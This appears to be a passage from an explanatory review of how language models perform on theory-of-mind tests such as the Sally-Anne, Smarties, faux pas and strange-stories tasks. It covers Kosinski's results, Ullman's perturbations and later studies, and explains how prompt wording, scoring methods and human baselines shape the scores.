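# False-belief, indirect-request and irony tests on language models, and how prompting changes the scores

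## What the tests ask and how a language model takes them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Psychologists usually test it with short stories. In one of the best known, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The person taking the test must say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know the chocolate was moved. Someone who answers "the drawer" has said where the chocolate is, not where Maxi thinks it is.

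Since 2022, researchers have tested large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, on stories like these. Recent models answer almost all the standard versions correctly. Models have beaten the human average on some tests, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that their scores depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompt and how the developer trained the model. Prompt sensitivity is a change in score when the wording or the instructions change but the problem stays the same.

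Scores can change a lot with the question and the prompt. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave a set of stories to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time. Adding a reminder of the mental state to the prompt raised correct predictions to 63.2%. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that the answers of newer reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, held up better when the wording or the story changed. How to interpret any of these scores depends partly on what the tests measure, and psychologists designed the tests for children and patients.

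### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched four 30-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling or lying outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen, handed her two photographs in a box and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the person stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Her three errors were all on the same problem, in which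 a box weighed down with cement blocks stood in the way.

Premack and Woodruff thought the chimpanzee Sarah had understood what the person wanted and knew, but they considered other explanations at length. They ruled out that she had simply matched objects in the photograph to objects in the video, because every object appeared in every video. She might also have been completing a familiar sequence, having climbed and reached for things herself, or choosing what she would do in the person's place. They acknowledged that the experiment could not exclude either possibility. Every later test of theory of mind, including those for machines, has had the same difficulty, because a right answer counts as evidence only to the extent that nothing simpler would have produced it.

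### False-belief tasks

Psychologists working with children chose to test false beliefs because the answer shows whether a child is using the person's belief or the facts. If Maxi's chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, his belief would match the facts, and a child could answer correctly by thinking about the chocolate and ignoring Maxi.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the Maxi story in 1983. They tested children aged three to nine with two such stories, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Researchers call this form of the task unexpected transfer. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 for autistic children. In their version, a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, a puppet called Anne moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look.

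The other common form is the unexpected-contents test. A child sees a crayon box, says it contains crayons, then opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, describe the best-known version, which uses a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets. In a variant, the experimenter asks the child what they themselves thought was inside before they looked.

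Three-year-olds tend to fail these tasks by consistently saying that Maxi will go to the drawer, rather than by guessing. Four- and five-year-olds often pass. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, in every country and with every version of the task.

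Psychologists disputed for years whether three-year-olds really lack the concept of false belief, in a debate much like the present one about language models. Some held that young children understand false belief but fail the test because it gives them too much to remember or asks a confusing question. Experimenters therefore varied the test. They asked where Maxi will look, where he thinks the chocolate is, or where he will say it is, and they presented the move as an accident or as a trick on him. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) tested the missing-concept explanation against three rivals, including that children forget the facts of the story or misread the question, and favoured the missing concept. Wellman and colleagues found that details of the task did matter. A statistical model with age, country and four features of the task accounted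 for 55% of the variation in scores. But children still improved with age on the easier versions, so Wellman and colleagues concluded that the children's understanding itself had changed.

*Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reported research that challenges that conclusion, suggesting that children pass reliably only at six or seven. On this view, a child can answer "the cupboard" without understanding what Maxi believes, because the story has only two hiding places. The child could reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he will get it wrong and go to the other place. Adding a third hiding place reveals this shortcut, because "the other place" could then mean either of two places.

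### Hints, irony, faux pas and strange stories

Healthy adults find false-belief tasks easy, so psychologists wrote harder tests, several of them for clinical groups. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) combined four of these harder tests with the false-belief task in one battery, a set of different tests for the same kinds of test-taker. Each story with its questions is an item. The examples below, except for the faux pas story, are invented in the style of the originals.

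The hinting task comes from research on schizophrenia. For example, Rosa is dragging two heavy bags upstairs when a neighbour passes her with empty hands. Rosa says, "These stairs get longer every year." The question is what she really means. A correct answer must give both her meaning and the action she wants, which is for the neighbour to take a bag. Linguists call this kind of remark an indirect request.

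For the irony test, Strachan and colleagues adapted stories from an eye-tracking study of how autistic people read irony. In a story of this kind, Nina's brother offers to mend her bicycle but makes it worse, and Nina says, "Great work." The test-taker must say whether Nina believed what she said. In the matching literal story, the bicycle works perfectly and Nina makes the same remark, so a test-taker who treats every remark as ironic loses points.

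The faux pas test dates from 1999, when Baron-Cohen and others gave it to typically developing children and to children with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism. In one story, Jill has moved house and just put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The four questions that follow cover whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, a fact from the story, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. To answer them all correctly, the reader has to see that Jill will feel hurt and that Lisa didn't know.

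Francesca Happé wrote the strange stories, published in 1994, as an advanced test for children and adults, including autistic people who already passed the simpler tasks. In a story of this kind, Omar burns the dinner, and his guest leaves half of it and tells him she is too full to finish. The person taking the test has to explain why she says that. Markers give 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how complete the explanation is and whether it refers to what someone thinks or feels. "To spare his feelings" scores higher than "because the food was burnt". Other stories involve jokes, misunderstandings and double bluffs, in which a character tells the truth because they expect the listener to disbelieve it.

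### What a good test needs

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two conditions for such tests that later work on language models has adopted.

A test of reasoning about other people's mental states must meet two conditions. The first is non-merging, which means that the other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own. If Maxi and the child taking the test both think the chocolate is in the drawer, the child could answer "the drawer" based on either belief, so the answer isn't evidence that the child is reasoning about Maxi's belief. The second is mentalizing, which means that no simpler process should be enough to get the answer right.

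The obvious simpler process for a language model is matching words. *FANToM* (2023), a set of test conversations for language models, includes wrong answers that share many words with the text, so that a model relying on overlap will choose them. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) uses sixteen versions of each false-belief story, varying whether the character knows the object has been moved, which place the text mentions first and which it mentions last. A model that always picked the place mentioned last would score no better than chance. The battery of Strachan and colleagues includes true-belief stories, in which nobody has moved the character's object, for a similar purpose.

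Non-merging is harder to apply. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model usually receives the whole story as input and so has access to everything any character knows, which can make it hard to tell whether an answer reflects a character's belief or just the text. This objection seems weaker for Maxi than for many other items, because a model answering from full knowledge of the story would say the drawer, and the right answer is the cupboard. Comparing models with people raises a different concern. A person has to set aside what they know to answer from Maxi's point of view. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model without a body or a viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside, in which case equal scores would not mean that the two had overcome the same difficulty.

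### The tests barely agree with one another

People who do well on one of these tests generally don't tend to do well on the rest, which suggests that the tests don't all measure one ability. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reviewed the published correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across 27 samples, strange stories had an average correlation of 0.089 with a test that asks people to read mental states from photographs of eyes, so one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Strange stories did not correlate significantly with the faux pas test, nor did the eyes test with the hinting task, and even different false-belief tasks sometimes failed to agree. Jones and colleagues conclude from this review and a 2017 study by Elizabeth Hayward and Bruce Homer that success on a single task is weak evidence of theory of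 mind in general.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that psychology is wrong to say autistic people lack a theory of mind, but some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. A non-significant correlation in a sample of fifty people is compatible with a modest real one, and it is not very surprising that a test with photographs and a test with stories give different results. The average over 27 samples is stronger evidence.

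The tests also depend heavily on language. In one study, comprehension of spoken language predicted nearly half of the variation in false-belief scores, and in another, vocabulary predicted more than three quarters of the variation in scores on strange stories. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) raises the possibility that the tests also partly measure general cognitive ability. Language probably helps children develop the ability being tested, too. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, deaf children whose parents can hear often pass the usual milestones years late, probably because they miss so much talk about what people think and want. Still, a test that relies on vocabulary and comprehension favours a program trained entirely on text.

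In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The weak correlations cast doubt on it even when people take the tests.

### Giving the test to a model

The researcher writes the story and its question into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. A system prompt with general instructions on how to behave often comes first. Strachan and colleagues told their Llama 2 models only that they were a helpful AI assistant, while de Haan and colleagues, in several of their tests, asked for accurate, brief answers. Asking for brevity can make a model less likely to work through the story.

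A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so answers hardly vary. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less likely ones. Researchers often use zero so that others can repeat the result, but users cannot set the temperature on many reasoning models.

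Because a model's answers can vary, researchers repeat the test. Strachan and colleagues ran each test in fifteen chats per model, with all the items of a test in one chat. Nothing carried over between chats, but within a chat the input included the earlier items and answers. They treated the fifteen chats as fifteen observations and compared them with about fifty people per test. The arithmetic is sound, but the people differ in age, schooling and patience, while the chats all come from one model and vary only by chance.

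There are two main ways to score. One compares the probabilities of two continuations. Jones and colleagues broke off their false-belief stories at a sentence such as "X thinks the book is in the" and looked at the probability of each location as the next word. For the Maxi story the measure would be

log p(cupboard) − log p(drawer)

and the model is right if the result is above zero. Suppose, to invent some figures, that "cupboard" gets 0.30 and "drawer" gets 0.10. The difference in natural logarithms is about 1.1, and the model passes, even though 0.60 of the probability went to other words. Some phrases are also likelier than others whatever the story says. For longer continuations, Jones and colleagues therefore corrected for how probable each one was without the story. The method is exact and needs no human judgement, but it registers a preference between two given options before the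 model has written a word.

The other way is to let the model answer freely and have people mark its answers, which the strange stories and the hinting task more or less require. Jones and colleagues mixed human and machine answers to the strange stories and gave them to two markers who did not know that a machine had written any of them. A third person settled disagreements. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, five experimenters marked the answers, including a shared portion as a check, and initially agreed on over 95% of that portion. When asked whether a speaker meant an ironic remark, GPT models occasionally began with "yes" and then explained that the speaker did not mean it. The markers scored these answers by the explanation.

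A human baseline is the scores of people given the same items and scored the same way, and it depends on who stays in the sample. For the false-belief task, Jones and colleagues took data from 1,156 people recruited online and kept 613. Nearly all the others had failed a check on where the object was at the start or the end of the story. The model is therefore compared with attentive readers, which seems fair for measuring what people can do but less fair for measuring what they usually do.

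Two problems can inflate a score under either method. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, which means the model may have memorized the right answers. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every published test and checked whether scores fell. They admit that this is a weak safeguard for false-belief and faux pas items, which follow such a regular pattern that a new story with new names is essentially the same item. A stronger check is a perturbation, a small change to an item that alters the correct answer or removes a familiar cue. The second problem is response bias, a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the story. The faux pas test is highly vulnerable to this bias because the right answer to "Did Lisa know?" and its equivalents is always no.

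Training also affects scores. A model trained only to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Instruction tuning trains the model further to follow requests. Safety tuning trains it further to be cautious or to decline some requests, and that caution can lower its score on a test that rewards a confident guess about what Lisa knew.

Finally, a model may write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before its answer. A line such as "let's think step by step" is often enough to elicit one, and reasoning models are trained to produce one. De Haan and colleagues caution that a chain of thought does not always show how the model actually reached its answer.

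## Forty false-belief tasks and the small changes that broke them

In 2022 GPT-3, one of the largest language models of the day, still did badly on false-belief stories. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested the model, which OpenAI had released in 2020, on 1,861 questions from a collection called ToMi. A program writes the ToMi stories by filling the Sally-Anne pattern with random names, rooms and objects. In one story, James leaves the playroom, Jackson moves the beans from a treasure chest to the pantry, and the question is where James will look for them. Every question has two possible answers, the object's old place and its new one, so guessing would score 50%.

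GPT-3 got 90–100% of the factual questions right, such as where the beans really are. On questions about what a character thinks or will do, it got 55–60%, even with up to 24 solved examples in the prompt. With a few examples, it seemed to answer with the object's latest location, which is right only if the character saw the move. Sap and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would fix this. They argued that most published text leaves out what writer and reader both already know and doesn't show how a listener reacted.

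Four months later a preprint reported that the problem had largely gone away.

### Eight stories to a task

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted the preprint in February 2023 as *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. "Spontaneously" meant that nobody had trained the models for theory of mind. The study tested models on forty newly written tasks, twenty on unexpected contents and twenty on unexpected transfer. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of them in the early versions of the study, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

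In every one of those early stories the character held a false belief, so a model that always assumed the character was wrong would get full marks. Reviewers asked for changes, and Kosinski rewrote some stories and added controls. PNAS published the revised paper in 2024 under a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

In one of the contents tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which should be popcorn. In the other, she phones a friend and tells them what is in the bag she has just found, which should be chocolate.

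Three control stories remove the reason for Sam's mistake. In one, she opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to tell her what is really in the bag and warn her not to trust the label. In all three, she should tell her friend "popcorn". Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to detect a bias toward either word.

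The transfer tasks have the same structure. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves it to a box. In the controls, John watches the move, or Mark phones to say that the cat is now in the box, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

Each task has eight stories with two sentences each, and a model solves the task only by getting all sixteen sentences right. A model that guessed, with a 50% chance of getting each sentence right, would solve about one task in 65,000.

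Kosinski gave the forty tasks to eleven models. The smaller and older ones solved none. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compared these scores with children's average scores in the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, where six-year-olds scored about 75%.

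GPT-3-davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and from 60% to 20% with the controls. Much of its early success must have come from something that also made it answer "chocolate" when Sam knew that was wrong. GPT-4 fell far less, from 95% to 75% with both changes together.

### What 75% means under this rule

A strict rule makes the percentages look worse than the accuracy behind them. Suppose a model gets each story right with probability p, and that success on one story is independent of success on the others. Then

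P(task solved) = p⁸

A model that gets each story right with probability p = 0.9 would solve only 43% of the tasks. GPT-4's score of 75% would need a p of about 0.965, and even GPT-3-davinci-003's 20% would need about 0.82.

Independence is doubtful, though, because the eight stories in a task share their characters and objects, and a model that gets one wrong may well get another wrong. GPT-4 failed ten tasks. Its accuracy per story could be anywhere from 75%, if it got all eight stories wrong in each of those tasks, to 96.9%, if it got just one wrong in each. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore close to the highest possible value.

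The comparison with six-year-olds is also uneven because, as Kosinski notes, studies of people usually score less strictly. Children would presumably do worse if they too had to get every control and every reversal right, so "six years old" probably understates GPT-4's performance on these stories.

The models are unlikely to have earned their scores by memorizing answers. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. It is harder to rule out that the models memorized the pattern of such stories, since the Sally-Anne story appears throughout the psychology literature. Kosinski argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt the pattern to the controls.

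Kosinski illustrates a more direct check with the popcorn bag and cat stories. In the popcorn story, the model received one sentence at a time and had to complete sentences about Sam after each. After the first sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, GPT-4 chose "popcorn" for what Sam tells her friend about 99% of the time. "Chocolate" became more likely once the story mentioned the false label, and practically certain once it said that Sam doesn't look inside. A model that only counted words would not behave like this, because "popcorn" and "chocolate" occur equally often in the full story, but one that had learned how such stories usually go might.

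Language models' success on the standard tasks is no longer in dispute. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, list Kosinski's result among findings that suggest models can succeed on tests designed for people. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, start from that success and ask how the models achieve it. People still disagree about how much the success shows, a debate that began within weeks of the first preprint.

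### Ullman's perturbations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, slightly changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character would no longer hold the false belief. He gave the new versions to GPT-3-davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

Four of the perturbations concern Sam and the popcorn:

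- The bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn whatever the label says.
- Sam can't read, so the label means nothing to her.
- Before she comes into the room, a friend warns her about the label and says that the bag really holds popcorn. She believes the friend.
- Sam filled the bag with popcorn herself, and wrote the "chocolate" label herself.

The other four concern John, Mark and the cat:

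- The basket becomes a glass chest and the box becomes transparent plastic, so John can see the cat when he comes in.
- The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, instead of in them, and John looks around the room when he returns.
- Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him.
- The story hardly changes, but the question is now where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark is the one who moved it.

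Ullman asked two questions about each story. The first was what the character believes. The second was what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag, or, in the cat story, where John or Mark will look for the cat. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
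| Transparent bag | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend tells Sam the truth | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam wrote the label | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Transparent containers | chest | 94% | 90% |
| "In" becomes "on" | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John | basket | 97% | 94% |
| Question about Mark | basket | 99% | 54% |

The model got the first question wrong in all eight cases, usually with high confidence. It did slightly better on the second question, where it preferred the right answer in the transparent bag case and was close to even in the case that asked about Mark.

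Ullman originally reported that the model also got the second question wrong in the transparent-bag version. He later found that his prompt had contained two spaces instead of one before a sentence. The model preferred "chocolate" with the extra space and "popcorn" without it. Small changes to the prompt could therefore make this model's answers right as well as wrong.

The question about Mark is perhaps the most informative of the eight, because it needs no knowledge of glass or of how people use labels. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should look for it there. Ullman suggests that a model might learn from many Sally-Anne stories that people look for things where they aren't, and then apply this to everyone in the story. The item is slightly ambiguous because Ullman's version adds that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which a reader could take as a hint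 that something else happened to the cat. Even that reading gives no reason to choose the basket.

### Whether a few failures outweigh many successes

Kosinski's model had solved most of the tasks, so its average would still be good even after the eight failures Ullman had shown. Ullman thinks occasional failures are more informative than the average, and gives the example of a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is about 99%, but we shouldn't conclude that it can multiply, because a machine that had learned the method would not be limited to small numbers. It more likely memorized the small products. For the same reason, Ullman says we should start from a strong presumption that a language model does not have theory of mind.

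The argument works if the model fails because it lacks the ability being tested. Computing 213 × 261 requires only multiplication, but following a story about a glass chest also requires knowing that people can see through glass and will notice a cat. A model could lack either piece of knowledge and still reason well about beliefs.

Kosinski makes this objection in the revised paper, with an example from intelligence testing. Underprivileged children failed a test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3-davinci-003 may similarly have failed on transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency. Kosinski also replies that Ullman used only two of the forty tasks, and that a handful of examples cannot show how often a model fails. He adds that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, just as no number of white swans can prove that there are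 no black ones.

The point about swans is correct but only slightly weakens Ullman's argument, because he was arguing about who bears the burden of proof and did not claim to have proved a negative. The complaint about two tasks was fair, and other researchers had already addressed it.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's perturbations to Kosinski's whole set of stories, which gave them 183 items. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) GPT-4 was right on 97.5% of the original transfer stories, 83.3% of those where someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% of those where the question was about the other person. It was never right when the containers were transparent or when "on" replaced "in". The groups were small, with only 73 transfer items in all, but an unlucky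 choice of stories can't easily explain a score of zero.

An older model, GPT-3-davinci-002 from January 2022, did better on the changed stories, scoring 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the decline. People rarely write down the obvious, and stories in which a character is simply right tend to be dull, so a model trained on human writing may lean towards the surprising ending. Instruction tuning may also make a model treat every detail in the prompt as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

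One of their examples shows the habit plainly. Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. Asked where Natalie will look, ChatGPT chose box A and said that she had not seen Michal move the ring. Nothing in the story supports that explanation, though it would be correct in a Sally-Anne story.

The false-belief items were part of a larger comparison of fifteen models on six collections of social-reasoning questions. The best scores ranged from 96%, on stories about moving triangles and circles, to 27%, on faux pas stories. To get credit for a faux pas story, a model had to answer every question about it correctly, and always giving the most common answers would have scored 30%. On ToMi, the collection that Sap and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 scored highest, at about 70% overall, but it answered only 46% of the false-belief questions correctly.

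Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails at least one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, which is even stricter than Ullman's conclusion. I doubt anyone would apply this standard to people. Adults also make mistakes on these tests, and we attribute them to inattention or a badly worded question.

Ullman also considered how to judge future models that pass his variations. Kosinski's first preprint had argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it, in which case psychologists should reconsider using them on children. Ullman rejects this choice because we also take into account what is producing the behaviour when we judge whether someone has a mind. It would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but we can ignore a recorded voice that does the same. A test may therefore be good evidence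 about a child, who has heard far less language than a model has processed, but poor evidence about the model. This seems right, but it also means that no test score could settle whether a machine has theory of mind.

Ullman also did not want to supply a systematic set of variations, because developers could train a model on it until it passed, and we would still not know what the model had learned. He adds in a footnote that his own paper probably makes later researchers' work harder in the same way.

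### Where the model goes wrong with a transparent container

Kosinski's suggestion about transparency can be tested, and there was already a hint of a problem. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks under the strict rule, and each of those tasks included a story in which the character opens the container and looks inside, so GPT-4 usually answered correctly when the story mentioned looking. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that Shapira and colleagues found GPT-4 was right only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent and the reader had to infer that the character sees the contents.

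To find the step the model was missing, Pi and colleagues used a method called SCALPEL, which adds one piece of information to the story at a time to see which addition corrects the model's answer. In one of their fourteen stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to fill in what she loves eating, choosing between ice cream and jam. The researchers ran every story twenty times at a temperature of 1 to measure how often the model erred as well as which answer it preferred.

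GPT-4 got 20% of the unmodified stories right. As there were two options, this is far worse than guessing, and it means that the model was systematically following the label. The additions had very different effects:

- Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" left the score at 20%.
- Adding that anyone can see inside the container also left it at 20%.
- Adding that Anna looks at the container raised it to 40%.
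- Adding that she looks at the container and recognizes what is inside raised it to 90%.

The first two results count against Kosinski's explanation. If the model had not understood the word "transparent", plainer wording should have helped. The model apparently failed to infer that a person facing a transparent container would know what it contains.

Pi and colleagues wrote two more versions to test other explanations for the improvement. The successful addition lengthens the story, which puts more text between the label and the answer, so they wrote a sentence of the same length in which Anna recognizes what the label says. GPT-4 got 27%. Mentioning Anna's thoughts might also have helped by itself, so they tried a version in which she "visualizes" what is inside, and GPT-4 got 56%. Both scores beat the original 20%, so length and mental vocabulary explain some of the improvement, but neither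 comes near 90%. The researchers planned these two tests only after seeing the first results, and could run them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using. That older model never got much above chance, and its best score on any version was 54%.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns, since their repaired stories are no more similar to Kosinski's originals than the broken ones are. They also conclude that whatever ability it has is fragile. I find the second conclusion better supported. Writing that Anna recognizes what is inside comes very close to writing that she knows it is ice cream, which leaves little to infer about her mind. As Pi and colleagues point out, working out what people know from what is in front of them is a large part of theory of mind. The regatta defence is therefore only partly right, because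 the background knowledge the model lacked was knowledge about minds.

### Trying the changes on people

All of this depends on the changes being trivial for anyone who has theory of mind, which Ullman and those who built on his stories took for granted. Strachan and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked this, and they checked it in the supplement to their study.

They used three transfer stories: John's cat, a carton of orange juice that moves from a cupboard to a fridge, and some chocolate biscuits that a grandmother moves from a tin to a jar. Each story had a standard version and four others, each with one of Ullman's changes: transparent containers, "on" instead of "in", a warning about the move, or a question about the person who made the move. They recruited 757 people, about fifty for each of the fifteen versions, and gave every version to each model fifteen times, in a new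 chat each time.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the versions with transparent containers, "on" and the warning. Llama 2-70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, did similarly badly, though it consistently passed when the question was about the mover. People also failed the versions with transparent containers and "on". Like the models, they tended to answer that the character would look in the old place.

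Strachan and colleagues noticed that the moment at which the character's belief can change sets these two changes apart. If Mark phones John about the cat, John knows where it is before he gets home. If the question is about Mark, Mark has known all along because he moved the cat. But if the chest is glass, John still believes the cat is in it as he opens the front door, and he can only find out otherwise by looking once he is in the room.

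This makes the question ambiguous. Strachan and colleagues asked where John will look for the cat when he comes back home. Someone who left her keys on a hook will head for the hook when she comes in, even if the keys are now in plain view on the table, and will notice them a second later. Both "the hook" and "the table" are sensible answers to where she will look. The problem was worse for Shapira and colleagues, because one of their two questions asked where the character will look *first*.

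Timing is probably only part of the explanation. In the versions with "on", people still chose the old place even though the story says the character looks around the room. The stories also end by saying that the character doesn't know what happened while they were away, which encourages readers to think the character is mistaken. Some people may have recognized the pattern and stopped reading closely, as critics accuse the models of doing. Pi and colleagues suggest testing this by using their method on people.

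Whatever the reason, GPT-4's score of zero on the transparent-container and "on" stories no longer looks like good evidence that it lacks something people have. We can't say the same of Ullman's popcorn stories, because Strachan and colleagues did not test people on them. An adult seems unlikely to misread the story in which Sam can't read, but people misread the glass chest story, which also looked obvious.

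The warning remains the strongest evidence against these models, since people generally got it right and GPT-4 in 2023 mostly did not. The wording matters, though. In Kosinski's control, Mark phones to say that he *has* moved the cat and that it is now in the box, and GPT-4 placed John's belief correctly in the example Kosinski gives. Shapira and colleagues describe their version as one in which someone tells the character that the object has been moved, and GPT-4 got it right 83.3% of the time. In the version that GPT-4 failed, Mark says that he is *going to* move the cat, and the story later adds that John doesn't know what happened in the room. A reader has to see that John can expect the cat to be in the box without having heard that Mark moved it. De Haan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were steadier when a story changes.

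## Five tests given to three models and to people, and one question reworded

Kosinski and Ullman used only false-belief stories in their argument about language models. In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests (false belief, irony, hinting, strange stories and faux pas) to three models and to people. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in May 2024.

The models were GPT-4 (OpenAI's best at the time), its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Llama 2-70B, a Meta model that researchers could download and run themselves. The experimenters ran each test on each model in fifteen separate sessions, for a total of 75 sessions per model. They entered the stories on ChatGPT's website in April 2023 and ran Llama 2 with a script that October and November.

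For comparison, the researchers recruited 250 people online, about fifty for each test. All were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. Across the whole study, the researchers excluded thirteen participants because their answers did not address the questions or seemed to have been written by a language model. Another 900 people took part in a follow-up on faux pas and 757 in the check on Ullman's altered stories, bringing the total to 1,907.

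To check for contamination, the researchers wrote new stories for the four tests that were already public: three for false belief, four for strange stories, five for faux pas and six for hinting. The irony stories needed no such check because they were not publicly available as a test.

### How the models did

The table compares each model with people on the published stories. The irony test had only one set of stories, so the table uses that. The number in brackets is the effect size r, which runs from 0 to 1. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

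| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling, like people |
| Irony | above people (0.32) | below (0.64) | below (0.70) |
| Hinting | above (0.32) | no clear difference (0.06) | below (0.57) |
| Strange stories | above (0.60) | no clear difference (0.24) | below (0.41) |
| Faux pas | below (0.55) | below (0.72) | above (0.44) |

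GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except faux pas. Its lead was clear on the strange stories but slim on irony and hinting, where the p-value was 0.040 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Another group got much lower hinting scores from GPT-4. Llama 2 was the weakest of the three models overall, but it beat people on faux pas and on no other test.

The false-belief stories did not distinguish the models from one another or from people. All three models and the people said that the character would look in the original hiding place, though on the new stories five people made one error each, typically an answer like "in the room" that named neither hiding place.

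Memorized answers do not seem to explain the pattern. A model that had memorized the published answers should do worse on new stories, but only GPT-3.5 did, and only on the faux pas test. It had done so badly on the published faux pas stories that memorization can hardly have helped it. On the hinting test, both people and Llama 2 did better on the new stories, which suggests only that they were easier.

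*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-4's faux pas score in this study at about 60%, GPT-3.5's well below 50% and people's at about 90%. Llama 2 got every story right in fourteen of its fifteen sessions. It would be odd if the weakest model really understood social blunders better than GPT-4 and people, and most of the study's later experiments try to explain these results.

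### What GPT-4 got wrong

In the story about Jill's new curtains, her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The last of the four questions, "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?", matters most here. The expected answer is no, because a friend who knew would have kept quiet.

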